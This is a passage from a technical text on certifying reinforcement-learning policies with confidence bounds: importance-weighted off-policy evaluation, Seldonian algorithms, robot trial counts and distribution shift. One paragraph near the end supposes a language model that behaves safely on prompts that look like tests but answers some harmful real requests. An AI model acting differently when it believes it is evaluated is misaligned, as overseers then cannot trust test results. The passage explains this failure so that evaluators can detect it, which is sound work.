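The range is a problem for any analysis that requires a maximum. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) notes that importance sampling is unbiased but that its guarantees need a bound on the product of the ratios over all steps. Even a method that needs no maximum requires many more trials. To certify a mean of at least 0.5 in the two-junction example at α = 0.05, the information limit from the formula in section 7 is about 7 trials if the engineer runs the new policy and about 320 if she has only weighted returns from the old one.

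### Cutting off the largest values

Thomas and colleagues measured the effect on a simplified version of mountain car, a standard test problem in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. They recorded 100,000 trajectories of 20 steps from a mediocre policy and used them to evaluate an improved one. The weighted returns averaged 0.191. The largest one observed was about 316, while the largest possible value was about 10^9.4, or 2.5 billion. They compared four lower bounds at 95% confidence:

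| Bound | Result |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding | −5,831,000 |
| Empirical Bernstein | −129,703 |
| Anderson | 0.055 |
| Truncated empirical Bernstein | 0.154 |

The two negative results actually correspond to a maximum of about 1.5 billion, but these bounds are useless with either maximum. Anderson's bound does not depend on the maximum (section 3), but it discards the largest observed values. Here those were about 430 of the 100,000 values, and they supplied roughly 70% of the sample average.

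Thomas and colleagues obtained the best result by replacing every weighted return above a threshold c with c itself. Capping can only lower the mean, so a valid lower bound on the mean of the capped values is also valid for μ. The capped values lie between 0 and c, which allows the engineer to apply Maurer and Pontil's inequality with a range of c:

L = Ȳ − √( 2s² ln(2/α) / n ) − 7c ln(2/α) / (3(n − 1)),

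where Ȳ and s² are the mean and variance of the capped values. A high threshold makes the last term large, while a low one removes too much of the mean. In the mountain-car data the best threshold was about 100, which makes the last term only 0.009.

As with the shape of a band in section 3, the engineer has to choose c without looking at the data she uses for the bound. Thomas and colleagues set aside one twentieth of the trajectories to choose c. They used the mean and variance of this small sample to predict the bound for each c, took the c with the highest prediction, and computed the bound from the rest of the trajectories. They call the procedure ad hoc and suggest that a better method would also decide how much data to set aside.

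The theorem by Thomas and colleagues also allows a different threshold for each trajectory. This is useful when the records come from several behaviour policies, because the weighted returns then have the same mean but different ranges. Dividing each capped value by its own threshold puts them all between 0 and 1, so the inequality still applies. In their experiments, though, they used a single threshold.

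### Two million visits to certify a better advertising policy

For a more realistic test, Thomas and colleagues trained a simulator on data from the website of a Fortune 50 company. At each of 20 steps, a policy received 31 numbers describing the visitor and chose between two classes of advertisement. The return was the number of clicks, which was not rescaled here. The behaviour policy averaged 0.0765 clicks per trajectory and the evaluation policy 0.086, so most trajectories contained no clicks.

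With 2 million trajectories from the old policy, the truncated bound reached 0.077, just enough to certify an improvement at 95% confidence. The company's website received several hundred thousand visitors a day, so 2 million trajectories was about a week's traffic. Hoeffding's bound never rose above −22, even with 20 million trajectories.

An improvement from 0.0765 to 0.077 might not justify switching policies, so Thomas and colleagues collected 3 million more trajectories from the old policy, which raised the bound to 0.0803. They then deployed the new policy and added a million trajectories from it, which raised the bound to 0.081. If clicks are nearly independent, that last million alone would have given a bound of about 0.085. Pooling it with the older data made the bound worse because the method applied a single threshold to precise and imprecise observations alike.

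Under the same assumption, running the new policy for about 2,500 visits would give it an even chance of passing Gaffke's test against a baseline of 0.0765. Testing the policy without running it therefore took several hundred times as many trajectories.

### Lower variance and approximate bounds

Per-decision importance sampling weights each reward only by the ratios up to the step where it occurs, because a click at step 3 cannot depend on the advertisement shown at step 15. This usually lowers the variance. *Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Thomas, 2015) combined a normalised version of this method with the truncated bound. In an advertising test, 100,000 trajectories gave a lower bound of 0.447% on the new policy's click rate, above the old policy's observed rate of 0.432%. The new policy's true rate was about 0.496%, a somewhat larger improvement than in the earlier test.

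Approximate methods need even less data. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) reports that bootstrapping the weighted returns can reduce the data needed by a factor of ten, and that exact bounds need too much data for fields such as robotics. Its method reduces the requirement further by learning a model of the world from the records and simulating the new policy in it. The resulting bounds have no finite-sample guarantee, and a model that cannot represent the true dynamics stays biased however much data the engineer collects. Thomas and Brunskill's *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2016) blends model-based and importance-weighted estimates, which often reduces the mean squared error by orders of magnitude, but the method produces a single estimate rather than a bound.

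Student's t is less dangerous here than in section 7, where using it led to the certification of policies with rare failures. Weighted returns have rare large values instead, so a sample that misses them underestimates μ rather than overestimating it. Thomas tested lower bounds on such a skewed distribution, with samples of 5 to 2,000. The error rate of Student's t was below 5% and rose towards 5% as the sample grew. The bootstrap's error rate was slightly above 5%, while Anderson's bound and the truncated bound had no errors in a million trials per sample size.

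*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that if the current state contains everything relevant about the past, the lowest achievable variance grows polynomially rather than exponentially with the number of steps. The estimators that attain this variance rely on learned components that must become accurate enough as the sample grows, so the result does not provide a certificate for a given number of trajectories.

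An engineer who can choose the behaviour policy can pick one that lowers the variance. *Behaviour Policy Optimization* (2025) develops this approach. In the two-junction example, the ideal behaviour policy would produce each route with probability proportional to its return times its probability under the evaluation policy. Every weighted return would then be exactly 0.804. The engineer would need to know the returns in advance to construct this policy, but even a rough approximation can help.

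### Betting on weighted returns

The betting bounds of section 6 also work with weighted returns. Against a candidate mean m, each trajectory multiplies the capital by

1 + λ(wR − m), with λ between 0 and 1/m.

A huge weighted return can only increase the capital, so the engineer needs neither a maximum nor a threshold.

*Off-policy Confidence Sequences* (Karampatziakis, Mineiro and Ramdas, 2021) developed this method for contextual bandits, where each trial consists of one decision, and added a bet on the weights. The expected weight is exactly 1 when no actions are missing, so a sample whose weights average 1.3 contains too many heavily weighted trials. The extra bet can correct for this, but it requires a known maximum weight. In simulations, the method had an error rate close to the permitted 5% with the extra bet and was more conservative without it.

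One proposal is to keep a new policy in a staging area while the old one collects data, and to switch once the lower confidence bound on the difference in mean reward rises above zero. In a test on images of handwritten digits, the reward was 1 for a correct label. The old policy gave every label a probability of at least 1%, so the importance weights were at most 100. The new policy's mean reward was about 0.17 higher, and after 657 images the method established with 99% confidence that the new policy was better. An ordinary comparison that ran each policy on half the images needed 440. With only one decision per trial, evaluating the new policy without running it took about 50% more data, rather than several hundred times as much.

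*Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to behaviour policies that keep learning while they collect data. It uses the example of a drug trial to show why a bound should not depend on the largest weight. The trial gives a new drug to most patients with probability 1/5, but to a small high-risk group with probability 1/1000. Most weights for treated patients are then 5, but a bound that scales with the maximum would be based on 1,000.

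They also reduce the variance with a predictor r̂ of the reward. In place of wR, each trial contributes

w·(R − r̂(a)) + Σ e(a′)·r̂(a′),

where a is the action taken and the sum covers all possible actions a′. The mean is still μ, however poor the predictor. If the predictor is good, the large weights multiply only small errors. The contribution can now be negative, however, so the gambler must bet less to avoid a negative capital. Waudby-Smith and colleagues therefore cap the predictions. In their simulations, a higher cap made the bounds tighter in large samples and looser in small ones. Their fixed-sample intervals were also clearly tighter than the 2015 truncated bound in a simulated comparison at 90% confidence.

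These papers consider one decision per trial, but the simple bet on wR requires only that wR be nonnegative and have mean μ. It therefore also works for long trajectories if the engineer treats each trajectory as a single trial and weights it by the full product of its ratios.

*Bandit Simulation for Average Reward Inference* (2026) points out that standard off-policy intervals do not account for an evaluation policy that keeps adapting to its own history. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) objects that earlier bounds for capped weights grow without limit as the cap rises, and derives a bound that also covers uncapped weights.

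### Applying Gaffke's bound

Thomas and colleagues developed a new inequality in 2015 because the existing bounds either depended on an enormous maximum or, in Anderson's case, required identically distributed data, which ruled out records from several behaviour policies. The theorem that Vlassis and Thomas proved in 2026 removes both obstacles, since Gaffke's bound needs neither a maximum nor identical distributions. Although Philip Thomas co-wrote both papers, nobody appears to have published an application of the theorem to off-policy data, so what follows is an inference from it.

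Weighted returns are nonnegative, so the theorem applies to them directly if the trajectories are independent. Weighted returns from different behaviour policies all have mean μ when no actions are missing. If some behaviour policies omit actions, their means are lower. The result of Bissias and Learned-Miller in section 5 shows that Gaffke's bound then covers the largest mean, which still cannot exceed μ. Gaffke's and Anderson's bounds therefore remain valid in both cases.

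Suppose 100 trials of the old robot produce the four routes in exactly the expected proportions, 4, 16, 16 and 64. The weighted returns average 0.804, and the largest possible value is 16. The 95% lower bounds are:

| Bound | Result |
|---|---|
| Empirical Bernstein | −1.35 |
| Hoeffding | −1.15 |
| Truncated, with the best possible threshold | 0.11 |
| Anderson | 0.17 |
| Betting, constant stake of 4% | 0.32 |
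| Gaffke | 0.43 |

Gaffke's bound is the tightest and requires no threshold, stake or held-out data. If the engineer could instead run the new policy for 100 trials, with the routes again in their expected proportions, Gaffke's bound would be about 0.77.

The published figures for the mountain-car data suggest that the weighted returns had a standard deviation of around 3. Gaffke's bound would then have been roughly 0.175, compared with 0.154 from the truncated bound. In large samples, the multiplier on the main term is √(2 ln(2/α)), or 2.72, for the truncated bound and 1.645 for Gaffke's. The truncated bound therefore needs about 2.7 times as many trajectories, so using Gaffke's would reduce the 2 million in the advertising test to roughly 700,000. That is still hundreds of times more than running the new policy would take, because a tighter bound does not reduce the variance of the weights.

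Zhu and Duchi offer an alternative that also needs no maximum. They extend the Clopper–Pearson test to all nonnegative data and prove that the smaller of two p-values, one from this extended test and one from the best constant stake in hindsight, is itself valid. The test remains valid under the same kinds of dependence as SymPol (section 6). In their experiments it detected differences substantially more often than Anderson's, betting and empirical Bernstein methods, but they did not test it on off-policy data.

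As in section 6, the engineer should use a betting bound instead if she checks the result repeatedly or if the behaviour policy learns from earlier trajectories.

### When nobody recorded the action probabilities

All these guarantees require the true action probabilities of the behaviour policy. A program that chooses at random can log them. If the data come from doctors, the engineer must estimate the probabilities from the records, which may omit something that influenced the doctors. Suppose doctors give a drug mainly to patients who look strong, and nobody records how patients look. Treated patients then do better even if the drug has no effect, and a policy that prescribes it to everyone appears to be an improvement. Collecting more records narrows the interval but does not correct the error.

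*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) examines this problem in a registry of 129,000 stroke patients. Under one definition of the reward, the estimated improvement was 0.0101. The paper checked this result with an E-value, an epidemiological measure of how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to explain a result away. It is unrelated to the e-values used in betting methods. The E-value was 18 under the most cautious of three assumptions and 302 under the least cautious. The paper argues that these high values, which would normally be reassuring, were misleading because the confounding was part of the reward itself.

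## Learning a policy that must pass a safety test

Importance weighting lets an engineer evaluate any policy from the same past records, so she can also use those records to search for a better policy. A learning algorithm may compare thousands of candidates this way. But a confidence bound's guarantee holds only for a policy chosen without looking at the data used to compute the bound. If the engineer computes the bound for every candidate and deploys one that passes the safety test, the probability that she deploys an unsafe policy can be far above α.

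### Why the search breaks the guarantee

Suppose several policies all have means just below the threshold, and the engineer tests each one on fresh trials at α = 0.05. Each policy passes with probability up to 5%. The probability that at least one passes is up to 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% with two policies and up to 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64% with 20. If the tests share the same data, their errors are no longer independent, and the probability that at least one of N policies passes can reach Nα. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, illustrate the problem with two policies, for which the error probability can be as large as 2α.

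Selecting the policy with the highest average return also biases the estimate of its mean upward. If 20 policies each had a true mean of 0.76 and returns as variable as those in the example sample, the highest of their averages after ten trials each would typically be about 0.83, above the threshold of 0.8. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) explain that choosing the most ambitious policy that still looks safe creates the same bias, because it favours policies whose risk is underestimated.

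One remedy is to divide α among the candidates. With pass/fail trials and a required success rate of 0.95, each of 20 policies tested at 0.05/20 must pass 117 trials without a failure, instead of the 59 needed for a single policy tested at 0.05. This works for a short list fixed in advance, but a neural network has so many possible settings that each one's share of α would be practically zero.

The other remedy is to split the data, choosing a candidate policy with one part and testing it with the rest. With Hoeffding's bound, dividing α = 0.05 among 20 policies doubles the number of trajectories needed for a given margin. Setting aside one fifth of the data for the search increases that number by only 25%, however many policies the search covers. The one advantage of dividing α is that the engineer can choose the best of all the policies that pass, whereas after a split she tests only one.

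### One candidate, tested once

The algorithm of Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh takes a threshold, an error level and trajectories recorded under an old policy. It puts one fifth of the trajectories in a training set and the rest in a test set.

The algorithm then searches for a single candidate using only the training set. For each policy it considers, it predicts the mean return and the lower bound that the later test would give. The predicted bound uses the average and variance of the weighted returns in the training set but the number of trajectories in the test set. With 900 trajectories, for example, the search uses 180 and predicts the bound for a test on the other 720. Among the policies whose predicted bound reaches the threshold, the algorithm picks the one with the highest predicted return. If none reaches it, the algorithm picks the policy with the highest predicted bound.

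Finally, the algorithm computes the candidate's actual lower bound from the test set. It returns the candidate if the bound reaches the threshold and "no solution found" otherwise.

The test trajectories play no part in choosing the candidate, so the bound's guarantee applies to whichever policy the search picks. An unsafe candidate passes with probability at most α, which gives

P(an unsafe policy is returned) ≤ α · P(the candidate is unsafe) ≤ α.

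A poor search leads to "no solution found" more often, but it cannot push the error probability above α.

When the training set is small, the search tends to find a policy that looks exceptional on those few trajectories and then fails the test. Thomas and colleagues therefore also tried restricting the search to mixtures of the old policy and a new one. If the new policy has a share of one half and the old policy takes an action with probability 0.4, the mixture takes it with a probability between 0.2 and 0.7. The algorithm chooses the share by cross-validation, repeatedly optimising a policy on most of the training set and scoring it on the remainder.

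### How the bound affects the choice

Because the search predicts the test result, a looser bound affects both which policy the search chooses and whether that policy passes. In the delivery robot example from section 8, the old policy takes each of two shortcuts with probability 0.2, and its mean return of 0.564 is the threshold. Suppose the test set has 1,600 trajectories, with all routes in their expected proportions. The table gives the 95% lower bounds for four candidates.

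| Probability of each shortcut | Mean return | Empirical Bernstein | Gaffke |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.636 | 0.570 | 0.61 |
| 0.6 | 0.716 | 0.567 | 0.65 |
| 0.8 | 0.804 | 0.537 | 0.69 |
| 1.0 | 0.900 | 0.479 | 0.73 |

Capping the weighted returns, as the truncated bound does, would not raise any figure in the third column. If the search predicts these bounds correctly, it chooses the candidate with a mean of 0.716 when it uses the empirical Bernstein bound. With Gaffke's bound, it can choose the policy that always takes both shortcuts, which has a mean of 0.9. The looser empirical Bernstein bound favours policies close to the old one because their importance weights vary less.

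### Results, and what the low error rate means

Thomas and colleagues tested the method on a small grid world, the mountain car problem and an advertising simulator based on data from a Fortune 20 company. They set α to 0.05 and the threshold to an estimate of the old policy's mean. In mountain car, the method with the guaranteed bound produced a safe improvement with 900 trajectories, or 400 with cross-validation. With 50 trajectories and no cross-validation, it never changed the policy.

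They also developed an incremental version, Daedalus, which runs the algorithm repeatedly and collects new trajectories with the best policy approved so far. With bootstrap bounds, it improved the policy after as few as 50 trajectories, but these bounds carry no guarantee (section 7). With 200 trajectories and approximate bounds, Daedalus reached a mean return between 0.7 and 0.86 by collecting data with better policies, compared with about 0.6 for a single run.

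Repeating the procedure weakens the guarantee, however. Even if each candidate is independent of its test data, α limits the probability of error in each round separately, so the total over k rounds can reach kα. Assigning α/2 to the first round, α/4 to the second and so on would keep the total below α. The version used in the experiments also keeps old test trajectories after a policy passes. Those trajectories helped determine which policy ran next, and data from that policy influence the next candidate, which is then tested on the old trajectories. The guarantee therefore holds strictly only until the first change of policy. Thomas and colleagues accept this because they expect the bias to be small and the larger test set to help substantially.

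The observed error rate was below 0.6% in mountain car and zero in the other two problems, although the method allowed 5%. Part of this gap comes from slack in the guaranteed bound, which made no errors in Thomas's test on skewed data (section 8). But the bootstrap had no slack in that test, and its error rate in mountain car also stayed below 0.6%, which suggests that slack is not the whole explanation. An error requires an unsafe candidate, and the search looks for good ones. If only one candidate in ten is unsafe, even a bound with no slack makes errors in at most 0.5% of runs.

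The low error rate therefore does not show that the bootstrap is safe, or that an engineer could raise α to 40% and still make errors only 5% of the time. The error rate could be much closer to the limit on a problem where most candidates are unsafe. The advertising results also come from only ten runs, and ten runs without an error give a 95% upper bound of 26% on the probability of an error in a run.

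### Seldonian algorithms

In 2019 Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, extended the idea to machine learning in general. They call an algorithm Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*, if it satisfies

P( g(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − α,

where D is the data, a(D) is the policy or model that algorithm a produces from them, and g measures undesirable behaviour, with positive values unacceptable. The 2015 algorithm is the special case in which g is the threshold minus the mean return. "No solution found" counts as acceptable. An algorithm can have several such constraints, each with its own error level.

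The constraint applies to the algorithm rather than to a particular policy because a given policy is either safe or unsafe, and only the data are random. The user must be able to recognise undesirable behaviour but need not know which policies cause it. For a delivery robot, the user could score each trial −1 if it includes a collision and 0 otherwise, then require that the new policy not lower the average score.

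Thomas and colleagues reserve "Seldonian" for algorithms with a valid bound. They call algorithms that use Student's t or the bootstrap "quasi-Seldonian" because these depend on reasonable but false assumptions.

Their main reinforcement learning experiment was quasi-Seldonian. It concerned the insulin that a person with type 1 diabetes injects before a meal:

dose = (blood sugar − target)/CF + carbohydrates/CR.

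The algorithm had to improve CF and CR, two settings that differ from person to person. It was tested on a simulated patient, who ate three meals a day of random size at random times. The US Food and Drug Administration accepts the simulator as a substitute for animal trials. Each day's settings were drawn at random from a range like one a physician might propose. The algorithm could then narrow this range to one of 27 smaller ones, each a quarter of its size. The objective penalised both high and low blood sugar, and the constraint was that low blood sugar, the more immediate danger, must not become more common.

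Because there were only 27 candidates, the researchers did not split the data. They divided the 5% error level among 28 Student's t bounds, one for each candidate and one for the original range. In 200 runs, the algorithm never returned a range that made low blood sugar more prevalent. It sometimes found a solution with one month of data and always did with five. The same method without the constraint often made low blood sugar more prevalent with little data, and it needed about 75 days of data to become safe 95% of the time. The constrained algorithm began to return solutions frequently at about the same point, so the safety test caused little delay in this case.

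The experiment does not establish a guarantee for patients. With 75 days of data, each candidate range contains only about 19 days. A dangerous low that occurs once in several hundred days would probably not appear among them, and Student's t is unreliable in that situation (section 7). Time spent with high blood sugar also rose, because the constraint did not cover it. When the researchers constrained high blood sugar instead, the algorithm satisfied that constraint in all 32 runs.

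### Recent work with language models and robots

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to language models. The policy is the model, and a trial is its response to a prompt. One network, trained on human preferences, scores how helpful a response is, and another scores how harmful it is. Training maximises helpfulness while keeping the average harm score, plus a margin, below a limit. This margin is wider than the one in the final test because training compares many models on the same data. The finished model is then checked with a single Student's t test on held-out prompts.

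With α = 0.1, the method returned no unsafe model in 30 runs. If the runs are independent, the Clopper–Pearson 95% upper bound on the error probability is 9.5%, just within the permitted 10%. All 30 candidates passed the test and were safe, so the experiment did not show whether the test would stop an unsafe one. In a separate comparison with one run at each of five harm limits, an earlier method without a safety test exceeded the two strictest limits, while the new method met all five. The certificate covers the harm score, so its value depends on how accurately the network that assigns the scores measures harm.

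In *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork*, Zorzi, Castellini and colleagues (2025) consider a robot that must work with unfamiliar partners, such as other companies' robots in a warehouse. Their algorithm divides α among a fixed list of policies and returns the best one that passes the safety test. To reduce the variance of the weighted returns, it infers from the records which type of partner the robot faced and uses this to predict outcomes. The bound remains valid even when these predictions are wrong, because the algorithm uses one part of the data to make them and the rest to compute the bound. Zorzi and colleagues report that the method consistently found reliable policies and needed less data than standard baselines.

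When a simulator is available, the engineer can run each candidate policy instead of reweighting old records. *SMC-ES* (Curcio, Mancini and Tronci, 2026) alternates between training and testing. If a test finds a scenario in which the policy violates a requirement, that scenario is added to the training. The loop ends when a test finds no violation, and the certificate gives an upper bound on the probability of a violation at a stated confidence level. One of the certified policies controls a simulated humanoid that must move without falling.

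Any loop of this kind tests many policies, so the tests must share α for the guarantee to cover the whole process. Suppose the permitted failure rate is 1%, the total α is 0.05, and the engineer halves the error level for each new test, starting at 0.025. The twentieth test would require 1,678 runs without a violation, compared with 299 for a single test at the full 5%. That many runs is often practical in a simulator but rarely with a physical robot.

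### When the answer is "no solution found"

An algorithm with a safety test often returns nothing when data are scarce, and critics can object that this makes it of little use. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge in their 2019 paper that an algorithm that always returns "no solution found" satisfies the definition. They reply that returning nothing usually does no harm where a policy is already in place, because the engineer can keep using it. This reply is weaker if the existing policy is harmful, and they concede that their approach may not suit cases where a new decision is unavoidable.

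They also argue that a shortage of data does not justify using a method without any safety guarantee, and recommend quasi-Seldonian algorithms as a compromise. The safety of this compromise depends on the data, since Student's t is usually conservative with weighted returns but not with direct tests of a policy that rarely fails. Using Gaffke's tighter bound in the held-out test would avoid the compromise by reducing the data needed while keeping the guarantee, provided the trajectories are independent.

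"No solution found" can also be informative. Thomas and colleagues give the example of two definitions of fairness that no predictor can satisfy at once. A Seldonian algorithm given both as constraints should almost always return "No solution found", however much data it has.

Prinster and colleagues avoid an empty result by blending the new policy with one already known to be safe. Their method limits how many times more likely an action can be under the blend than under the safe policy. It starts with a limit so strict that the blend is identical to the safe policy, then relaxes it until the estimated risk would exceed the user's tolerance. This estimate includes an allowance for one unseen worst case. In an experiment on designing molecular sequences, more than 80% of the new policy's proposals were unusable without this control. A moderate limit slightly improved the best design found,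 probably because the search wasted fewer evaluations.

This guarantee is weaker than a Seldonian one because it limits only the average risk over all the data sets the engineer might have collected. With a tolerance of 5%, one data set in ten could lead to a policy with a risk of 23% if the other nine led to policies with a risk of 3%. The guarantee also includes a term that depends on how much replacing one record can change the chosen limit.

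If the algorithm returns "no solution found", splitting the same data differently and running it again gives an unsafe policy another chance to pass. Three attempts, each at α = 0.05, can have a total error probability of up to 15%. An engineer who wants the option of trying again should reserve part of α for it before the first test and collect new test data for each attempt.

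## Certifying a policy by running it, and the assumptions that can fail

The methods in the last section end with a test on data that played no part in choosing the policy. If the engineer can safely run the policy, she can collect that data in new trials. With a physical robot, someone must reset the scene before each trial and record the result afterwards. Most studies therefore test a policy only 20 to 40 times, according to *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025).

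### What fifty robot trials can certify

Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024), in *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, tested a robot arm that had learned from human demonstrations to pour ice from a red cup into a sink. During training the table held no other objects. When the researchers added objects that were not red, the arm succeeded in 38 of 50 trials. When they added a second red object instead, it succeeded in only 4 of 50. The 95% lower bounds on the two success rates are 0.641 and 0.035, so a user who requires a 60% success rate could accept the policy in the first setting but not in the second.

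Vincent and colleagues add a random number between 0 and 1 to the count of successes before inverting the binomial test. With 38 successes in 50 trials, their lower bound lies between 0.640 and 0.662, the Clopper–Pearson bounds for 38 and 39 successes. They prove that no valid lower bound has a smaller average shortfall, the amount by which the bound falls below the true success rate. With 50 trials, the average shortfall is at most 0.118, whatever the true rate.

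*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of research on robot hands, estimates that measuring one policy's success rate to within ten percentage points takes about 100 real trials. Comparing two policies takes more trials because both rates are uncertain. *Physical AI* calculates that detecting the difference between success rates of 0.6 and 0.7 with 80% probability, at a 5% significance level, takes about 356 trials of each policy.

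### Stopping a comparison early

A comparison with a fixed number of trials wastes trials when one policy is clearly better. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) introduces STEP, a test that can stop after any pair of trials. The engineer sets a maximum number of pairs in advance, and STEP divides the error level equally among them. For each number of pairs, a linear program then chooses the combinations of success counts at which to stop and declare the new policy better. It includes as many combinations as possible while keeping the accumulated error within the limit whenever the two true success rates are equal, which is the hardest case.

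In one experiment, a two-armed robot folded a towel using an early and a late version of the same policy. The early version succeeded in 56% of 50 trials and the late version in 92% of 50. STEP would have reached a verdict after 19 trials of each version if the maximum had been set at 50, and after 23 if it had been set at 500. In another experiment, a robot arm placed a carrot on a plate. It succeeded 68% of the time in one set of scenes and 59% in another where distracting objects appeared more often. STEP reached no verdict after 100 trials in each set. If those were the true rates, reaching a verdict reliably would require allowing up to 500 trials.

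Scores with partial credit can separate policies faster. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, compare policies with a betting test called N-SCORE. Each pair of returns multiplies the gambler's capital by

1 + ξ(R₁ − R₀),

where R₁ and R₀ are the returns of the new and old policies, and the gambler chooses ξ between 0 and 1 from earlier results. If the new policy is no better, this factor averages at most 1, so Ville's inequality applies.

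In a replay of an earlier comparison on five household tasks, where two policies each ran 50 times per task, STEP needed 376 of the 500 trials with pass/fail results, while N-SCORE needed 286 with partial credit. The general betting method of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas needed only 260, so most of the reduction came from the finer scores rather than the new test. The reduction was larger in simulation, where N-SCORE needed 598 of 2,000 trials and STEP needed 1,280.

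### Adding simulated trials

A simulator can run thousands of trials cheaply, but its average score may be wrong. Badithela and colleagues correct it with a method called SureSim. They run a small number of trials both on the robot and in simulation, with the same object in the same position, and run many more in simulation alone. The estimate of the mean return is

average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score),

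where the second average covers only the paired trials. The correction removes the simulator's bias, and a betting bound applied to the combined data gives a valid interval at any sample size.

The method helps only if the differences between real and simulated scores vary less than the real scores. If real and simulated scores have the same variance σ² and have correlation ρ with each other, their differences have variance 2σ²(1 − ρ), which is below σ² only when ρ exceeds one half.

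The experiments of Badithela and colleagues fit this pattern. They used 60 paired trials of policies that pick up objects. For a policy trained to pick up only a tomato, the correlation was 0.72, and 700 extra simulations reduced the average width of a 90% interval from 0.187 to 0.16. Without a simulator, they would have needed over 25% more real trials to get the same width. For a second policy, the correlation was 0.59 and the saving was about 20%. When they removed the hardest starting position for that policy, both the correlation and the saving fell to about zero. More simulations could not have helped, because the uncertainty in the correction depends on the 60 real trials.

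*Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026) avoids paired trials by using simulators only to choose bets. Each simulator predicts a mean and a variance for the real returns. The gambler gives more weight to simulators whose predictions have fitted the results so far, and sets the next stake from the weighted predictions. Only real returns change the capital, so a bad simulator can loosen the bound but not invalidate it.

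In tests on synthetic data and three robots, their intervals were on average 52% narrower than those of nine other methods. With at most ten real trials, the reduction was only 10%. The average includes loose methods such as Hoeffding's, so the gain over the best alternative was smaller. For two of the robots, which had no matching simulator, they used a collection of artificial distributions. Those distributions contained no information about the robots, so the gain there came from better betting. Even with a perfect simulator, ten successes in ten trials cannot raise this kind of lower bound above 0.741, the limit from section 1.

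If running the new policy is too dangerous, the engineer can train it in simulation and test it on records of the current policy, using the importance weights of section 8. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, do this for a cost that must stay below a limit. Capping large weights lowers the estimated cost and can make an unsafe policy look safe, so they assume that no weight exceeds the cap and check whether the capped weights still average 1. To cover an unlimited series of updates, their method divides α into successive portions of α/2, α/6, α/12 and so on.

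### How many miles a driverless car needs

When accidents are rare, certification takes a very large number of trials. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far autonomous vehicles would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Human drivers in the United States were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the zero-failure formula, showing with 95% confidence that a vehicle is at least as safe takes about 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or 275 million, miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years.

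At the time, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles, according to Paddock, quoted in Fortune (2016). Driving that far without a death gives an upper bound of 230 deaths per 100 million miles, about 200 times the human rate. By September 2025, Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in several American cities, had reported about 127 million miles without a human driver. These miles do not all count towards one certificate, because the formula applies only to a single, unchanging policy and Waymo updates its software.

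Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths. Fortune gives national figures for 2013 of 2.29 million injuries in 3 trillion miles, and at that rate the same formula requires only about 3.9 million miles without an injury. But a low injury rate does not guarantee a low death rate, because a vehicle could avoid minor collisions and still fail in the rare situations that kill people.

### When deployment differs from the test

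A certificate applies only to the conditions from which the engineer drew the trials. The second red object in the ice-pouring test shows how much a small change can matter, and people are bad at predicting which changes will matter. In simulation, Vincent and colleagues found that recolouring a can and the floor made one policy perform much worse, while recolouring a cube hardly affected another. The towel-folding comparison used five starting arrangements, ten times each, so its result strictly applies only to those five.

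The best remedy is to write down the intended conditions before testing and draw each trial from them at random. If the engineer expects new conditions in at most a share δ of deployed trials, she can assume the worst case, in which all of those trials score 0. A lower bound L then becomes (1 − δ)L. For the example sample, a 5% share of new conditions lowers Gaffke's bound from 0.617 to 0.586. The engineer has to justify δ with evidence from outside the test, since the trials contain no information about conditions they left out.

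A language model can behave differently in deployment than in testing, even when users make the same kinds of request as the testers. Suppose a model refuses every harmful request that looks like a test but answers some of the others. If the test prompts all look like tests, the model passes however many there are. Adding more prompts tightens the bound on its mean failure rate in testing, but that bound does not apply to deployment.

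The model can do this only if test prompts differ from real ones. If a prompt is equally likely to come from the test or from real use, and the best possible classifier identifies its source only 55% of the time, the model's mean returns in the two settings can differ by at most 2 × 0.55 − 1 = 0.10, provided the prompt is the model's only input. The engineer can make test prompts more like real ones by sampling them from real requests and presenting them in the same format. She can also train a classifier to look for remaining differences, but if it finds none, the model may still respond to one that the classifier missed.

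### Trials that share a cause

*Physical AI* warns that robot trials may depend on one another because they share a setup, an operator or a period of continuous operation. Suppose a policy always succeeds on days when the robot's camera is well aligned, which are 80% of days, and always fails on the others. Its true success rate is 0.8. If the engineer runs all 50 trials on one day, she has an 80% chance of seeing 50 successes, which give a Clopper–Pearson lower bound of 0.94. The bound therefore exceeds the true success rate in four tests out of five, when it should do so in at most one in twenty.

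She can restore the guarantee by applying Gaffke's bound to the daily averages, treating each as a single return. The sample size is then the number of days, so certifying a success rate of 0.8 takes at least 14 days, however many trials she runs each day. Realigning the camera before every trial would make individual trials independent, but it would also change what she is testing unless the camera is also realigned before every run in deployment.

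Conditions can also drift during a test. Vincent and colleagues give the example of fading daylight. They recommend fixing the number of trials and the rule for choosing starting positions before collecting data. When comparing policies, the engineer should also randomise which one runs first, so that the changing light doesn't systematically favour one of them.

### Scores that miss the harm

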